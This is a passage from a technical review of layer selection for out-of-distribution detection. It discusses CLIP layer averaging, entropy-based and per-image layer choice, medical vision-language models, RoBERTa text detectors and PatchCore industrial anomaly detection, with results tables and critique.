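| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% | 60.90% | 39.36% |
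| **Average** | 42.27% | 30.70% | 45.61% | 29.01% |

In ViT-B/16, the average fell by more than 11 points, but SUN got eight points worse. Places improved by as much as SUN worsened. Both datasets consist of scenes, so the kind of image can't fully explain the change. The researchers write that scenes gain most because early layers retain layout and background, but in their results for this network, the largest reductions were on textures and plants.

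The gains did not extend to every setting. FPR95 fell from 45.16% to 41.61% in a CLIP ResNet but only from 37.16% to 37.09% in ViT-L/14. With Pascal VOC, which contains images of everyday objects, as the ID data, it fell from 40.20% to 26.97% in ViT-B/16 but only from 44.80% to 43.77% in ViT-B/32. The near OOD results for ImageNet were better than expected from the CIFAR experiments. AUROC rose from 73.53% to 80.98% on NINCO and from 62.71% to 70.44% on SSB-hard. FPR95 on SSB-hard was still 82.80%, so the detector accepted more than four in five of these images as ID.

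Most of the gain seems to come from averaging rather than from the entropy rule. Randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, but their results varied much more between draws, so the rule mainly helps by avoiding bad draws. The selection also needs to be repeated for each ID dataset, since only four of the 50 best combinations for ImageNet were also among the 50 best for Pascal VOC.

### Reading early layers through the last layer's head

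CLIP's projection is trained only on the last layer's features. When applied to layer 5, it may lose information in that layer's features, so the method could make early layers look worse than they are.

A transformer's skip connections partly justify applying the projection at earlier layers. The last layer's features are the features of layer 5 plus everything that later blocks add, so projecting layer 5 gives a partial sum of the final output, apart from the effect of normalization. This is informative if layer 5 already stores information along the directions that the projection keeps. If the information that distinguishes unfamiliar images lies along other directions, the projection removes it, and the score at layer 5 may be no better than chance even though a distance computed from the features themselves would detect the images. In ViT-B, the projection maps 768 numbers to 512, so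 it deletes at least 256 directions at every layer.

The bias probably affects the single-layer comparison more than the averages. A mismatched classifier would produce the nearly uniform class probabilities seen in the early layers of supervised ViTs, so they need not mean that the features lack information. Detectors that fit their own statistics to each layer, such as one-class SVMs and the Mahalanobis score, found strong signals in the early layers of CIFAR networks. The finding that the last layer is the best single layer therefore applies to scores read through the final head, and doesn't show that the last layer's features are best for every detector.

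The ResNet results raise a different doubt, about what the scores measure. The researchers justify the random matrix with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which a random projection roughly preserves distances between points. But MCM compares images with text vectors, and a random matrix doesn't align the two, so there is no reason to expect a goldfinch's early-stage features to lie near the vector for "a photo of a goldfinch". FPR95 still fell by two to five points on all four OOD datasets when the researchers included such layers. The drop probably doesn't come from recognizing the named classes. The scores may instead reflect general image statistics, which would differ between ImageNet photographs and textures.

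A direct test would train a new projection for each layer, or compute a distance from each layer's own features, and then repeat the comparison on the same networks.

### A different combination for each image

If textures stand out in early layers and scenes in late ones, no fixed combination of layers can be right for every image. Voyager, the detector in *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026), therefore picks the combination separately for each image. A small network takes the image's features, averaged over all layers, and selects one of 1,981 combinations of up to nine layers. Everything else in CLIP stays fixed.

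Training the small network requires both ID and OOD examples. De la Jara and colleagues used four ImageNet images per class as ID data and 5,078 Wikimedia Commons images as OOD data, retrieved with names that do not overlap with the ImageNet classes. The table compares ways to choose a combination for CLIP ViT-B/16, using the same scores at each layer.

| How the combination is chosen | Average FPR95 |
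| --- | --- |
| last layer only | 45.64% |
| one combination for all images, chosen on the web images | 34.60% |
| for each image, the combination with the highest score | 28.93% |
| for each image, by the trained network | 18.86% |
| for each image, using the true ID or OOD label | 7.06% |

The last row is much weaker evidence of how much improvement is still possible than it seems. When the best of 1,981 combinations is chosen for each image with the label known, even random scores would almost always include one on the correct side of the threshold.

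Choosing the layer for each image improves considerably on a fixed choice, but the 18.86% is optimistic for several reasons. Fresh random seeds gave 19.91% on average. In every ablation that De la Jara and colleagues ran on the test benchmarks, the chosen settings were also the best. The web search was restricted to animals, plants and man-made objects, and the iNaturalist test images are plants. When crops of the ID images replaced the web images in training, FPR95 rose from 3.93% to 22.01% on iNaturalist and fell slightly on Textures. The average with crops was 26.71%, still below the entropy rule's 30.70%, though the comparison isn't exact because Voyager's score at each layer also uses individual image patches.

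Voyager's advantage over the entropy rule almost disappeared in other networks. Its average was 28.62% against 29.01% in ViT-B/32, and 40.31% against 41.61% in the CLIP ResNet. Random combinations, with no training, reduced FPR95 by more than 12 points on most OOD datasets in both ViT-B networks. This agrees with the earlier finding that averaging accounts for much of the benefit.

### Medical images and the number of bins

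Medical images differ much more from CLIP's training data than ImageNet images do. UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP use CLIP's design but are trained on medical images and text. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applied MCM to every layer of UniMedCLIP. Early layers worked best on microscope images of tumour tissue, and middle layers worked best on brain MRI scans.

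The entropy rule was fragile on these small datasets because the entropy depends on the number of bins. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Under combination A, half the ID images score 0.45 and half score 0.55. Under combination B, the scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.75. With four bins, B's scores all fall into one bin (entropy 0) and A's fall into two (0.69), so the rule picks B, which has the lower entropy. With 16 bins, B's scores occupy four bins (1.39) and A's still occupy two, so the rule picks A.

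On brain scans, changing the number of bins between 4 and 64 lowered the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. The study therefore averages the entropy over five bin counts before choosing the layers. This raised BioMedCLIP's AUROC on near OOD scans from 50.0%, with 16 bins, to 97.3%. These near OOD scans were brain CT images, which look quite unlike MRI.

On the tissue images, the corrected rule gave UniMedCLIP an AUROC of 54.6% on near OOD images, little better than chance. It gave BioMedCLIP 36.4%, which is below chance and below the 52.7% from its last layer alone.

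A likely reason is that MCM suits many distinct classes, while these datasets have one or two classes described by a few similar prompts. Suppose ten prompts describe the same kind of tissue. An image whose cosine with every prompt is 0.3 has a score of 0.1, because the softmax divides the probability equally, and an image whose cosine with every prompt is 0.05 has the same score. The score measures how much better one prompt fits than the others, not how well the prompts fit overall. The finding that early layers are best on tissue images thus rests on a score that hardly works there, even at the best layers for near OOD data.

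### Replacing entropy with conditional mutual information

In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) measured entropy and detection performance for many combinations of UniMedCLIP's layers on the tissue images and found only a weak correlation between the two. This conflicts with the nearly linear relation in the CLIP experiments. The two studies used different networks, images, numbers of prompts and metrics (AUROC in *CLASP*, FPR95 in the CLIP experiments), so both findings may be right for their own setting. If so, entropy would be of limited use to a hospital choosing layers for tissue images.

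CLASP chooses layers and scores images differently from the entropy rule. At each chosen layer, it keeps the image's similarity to every prompt, not just the largest one. Two images can have the same largest similarity at every layer and still match the other prompts quite differently.

To rank the layers, the method starts from the last one and repeatedly adds the layer with the highest conditional mutual information,

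$$\mathcal{I}(\ell \mid \mathcal{R}) = \frac{1}{2K}\log\frac{\det \Sigma_{\ell\mid\mathcal{R}}}{\det \Sigma_{\ell\mid\mathcal{R},a}} .$$

Here $K$ is the number of prompts, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of layers already ranked and $a$ a compressed version of the last layer's visual features. The matrix $\Sigma_{\ell\mid\mathcal{R}}$ is the covariance of layer $\ell$'s similarities after removing what the ranked layers can predict linearly. The matrix $\Sigma_{\ell\mid\mathcal{R},a}$ also removes what $a$ can predict. With one prompt, if a layer's unexplained variance is 0.5 and falls to 0.25 once $a$ is known, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$. If the remaining variance is only noise, knowing $a$ doesn't reduce it, and the score is 0.

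The method goes down this ranking and keeps each layer that adds a direction of variation the layers ranked above it can't predict, provided the direction is strong enough to survive when any one source of ID images is left out. It stops at the first layer that adds no such direction. The final feature vector combines the prompt similarities at the chosen layers with 32 numbers that summarize those layers' visual features. On the tissue images, the method chose layers 3, 8 and 12, so with ten prompts the vector has $3 \times 10 + 32 = 62$ numbers. The detector fits a single Gaussian to the ID vectors and uses the squared Mahalanobis distance as the score.

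The table gives AUROC. The fourth column uses a Mahalanobis distance on visual features alone, without prompts. The chest X-ray rows use eight prompts.

| ID and OOD data | Network | MCM, last layer | Mahalanobis, visual features | CLASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tumour tissue, near OOD | UniMedCLIP | 47.3% | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| tumour tissue, near OOD | BioMedCLIP | 40.1% | 73.0% | 70.6% |
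| chest X-rays, other findings | UniMedCLIP | 54.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| chest X-rays, other findings | BioMedCLIP | 57.1% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| chest X-rays, children | UniMedCLIP | 78.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| chest X-rays, children | BioMedCLIP | 54.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| healthy brains, brains with tumours | UniMedCLIP | 38.9% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| healthy brains, brains with tumours | BioMedCLIP | 56.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% |

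The simpler Mahalanobis detector outperformed CLASP on tissue images with BioMedCLIP and matched it on children's X-rays with UniMedCLIP. Both detectors far outperformed MCM on tissue images. They fit a distribution to ID images (1,815 for the tissue task), while MCM uses only the prompts, so much of the gain comes from the kind of score rather than the choice of layers.

The healthy and diseased brains come from different collections, so differences in scanning or preparation may account for part of the perfect separation between them. No method did well at detecting new findings in chest X-rays, which is the cleanest test of semantic shift. CLASP's FPR95 with UniMedCLIP was 87.8%.

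Experiments with parts of the method removed show how little some of the machinery contributes:

- Replacing the ranking with an entropy ordering lowered the AUROC on tissue from 87.5% to 80.3%, and on chest X-rays with new findings from 65.4% to 63.2%.
- Ignoring correlations between features lowered it to 80.2% and 58.2%, a larger loss on the X-rays than the change of ranking caused.
- Using the prompt similarities of all layers gave 87.2% on tissue, almost the same as with the chosen layers, but 60.4% on the X-rays.
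- The prompt similarities alone reached 88.0% on tissue, and the visual features alone reached 66.5% on the X-rays. Each beat the full method on that dataset.

Islam and colleagues also repeated the selection ten times, each with about 80% of the ID images. The method picked the same layers as before in half the repetitions on tissue and in 30% on the X-rays, but the AUROC varied by less than a point around its mean. Several combinations of layers evidently work about equally well, as the random draws in the CLIP experiments also suggested.

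### Averaging layers in text models

Chen, Bi and colleagues tested layer averaging on text before most of this work on images, in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, to classify text such as film reviews or questions. Such a classifier usually uses the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text, and earlier detectors computed the Mahalanobis distance on that same vector. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all tokens at each layer, then averaged the results over all layers. They computed one distance from the combined vector, whereas the CLIP detectors compute a score at each layer and average the scores.

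| Features | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| special token, last layer | 96.74% | 17.42% |
| all tokens, last layer | 97.04% | 14.82% |
| special token, all layers | 97.38% | 13.26% |
| all tokens, all layers | 99.25% | 3.12% |

Choosing the layers carefully would have added almost nothing. For a network trained on SST-2, a set of short film-review snippets, Chen and colleagues searched for the best combination of layers on the test data. The best combination used seven layers and beat the average of all 12 by 0.3 points.

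The improvement depended on the kind of shift. Against IMDB, which also contains film reviews but much longer ones, the AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. When the OOD texts came from the same source as the ID texts but belonged to new classes, it rose from 83.4% to 83.8% on news articles and from 97.6% to 97.9% on requests to a digital assistant. Another test in the paper suggests why. A classifier trained to predict sentence length from the features had an accuracy of 48.6% with the usual vector and 91.3% with the averaged one. Length alone could separate many IMDB reviews from SST-2 snippets, but it wouldn't identify a new topic.

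These results come from small models that predate large chatbots. Later text detectors use depth in other ways. BLOOD (2024) measures how smoothly a transformer's features change between layers, and the dropout detector for specialized language models combines one p-value per layer. Linear probes on recent language models performed about equally well on middle and last layers, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether a detector would miss changes of style or length at the last layer.

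### Defects on a production line

Factories often have many photographs of good products and hardly any of faulty ones. Detecting a fault is then an OOD problem with the good products as ID data. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which uses the middle layers of a network trained on ImageNet, without training it on the products.

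PatchCore works with the four stages of a ResNet-like network, here WideResNet-50, and keeps the feature maps of stages 2 and 3:

1. For a 224 × 224 image, stage 2 gives a grid of 28 × 28 positions with 512 features each, and stage 3 a grid of 14 × 14 positions with 1,024. Averaging each position with its neighbours adds some context.
2. The method enlarges the coarser grid to 28 × 28 and joins the two, so that every image yields 784 vectors of 1,536 numbers.
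3. The vectors of all good images form a memory bank, which for 250 images holds 196,000 vectors. To save time, the method keeps a small subset that covers the bank as evenly as possible.
4. For a new image, it finds the distance from each of the 784 vectors to the nearest one in the bank. The largest of these distances, with a small correction, is the score.

On MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of products and surfaces, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1% with a quarter of its memory bank and 99.0% with 1% of it. An earlier method that fitted a Gaussian at each image position reached 97.9%. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) still uses PatchCore with stages 2 and 3 of the same network as its baseline.

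Detecting small faults requires taking the maximum over positions. Suppose the 784 positions vary independently with standard deviation 1, and a scratch shifts one of them by 10. The average over all positions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28$, and the scratch moves it by $10/784$, which is about 0.36 of that. A detector that averages each feature map would miss the scratch, while one that takes the maximum would easily catch it. Most of the OOD detectors described so far average over positions, so their results provide little evidence about small faults.

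Roth and colleagues advise against the last stage because its coarse grid loses the position and detail of small faults and its features are specialized for ImageNet's classes. Their tests support using the middle stages. Stage 2 alone did very well, and adding stage 3 improved the result. In a larger network, adding stage 1 located faults slightly better but lowered the AUROC for whole images from 99.4% to 99.2%.

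They switched to stages 3 and 4 for surveillance video of pedestrians, which resembles ImageNet photographs more than bolts and tiles do. The AUROC for locating unusual events was 91.8%, against 91.2% for the best earlier method. They did not report the result with stages 2 and 3 on the same video, so the result doesn't test their expectation that stages 3 and 4 would work better.

### Why a change of task can favour middle layers

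Training pushes a network to ignore details that don't matter to its task. A network that classifies bottles, for example, does better if scratches don't change its answer. This pressure is strongest in the layers closest to the output. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures that many tasks share, and they must preserve these features for later layers to use. If someone reuses the network to find scratches, the late layers may have discarded the information needed to detect them.

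If this is right, the best layer should be closer to the output when the new data resemble the training data. Linear probe results fit this. Odonnat and colleagues found that a ViT's last layers fell behind on datasets far from its pretraining data and recovered after fine-tuning on them. Detection results roughly fit too. With CLIP and ImageNet photographs, the last layer was the best single layer. Middle and early layers did better on brain scans and tissue images, and middle stages worked best on factory products.

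This ordering also has other possible explanations. The last stage of a ResNet has a 7 × 7 grid for a 224-pixel image, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 8 × 8 at stage 2. Middle stages could therefore be better for finding scratches because of their resolution, even if the last stage had no bias towards ImageNet's classes. A ViT keeps the same number of patches at every depth, so it would be a cleaner test of specialization. The scoring methods also differ. The ImageNet result relies on names of classes that CLIP recognizes well, PatchCore uses no names, and the medical results come partly from prompts that don't separate good matches from poor ones.

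Even after fine-tuning on the ID data, earlier layers keep their advantage for some kinds of OOD input. Averaging over the layers of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the ID task greatly improved detection when the style or length of the texts changed. Fine-tuning makes the last layer better at the ID task, but by the same logic it should also make that layer less sensitive to style and length.
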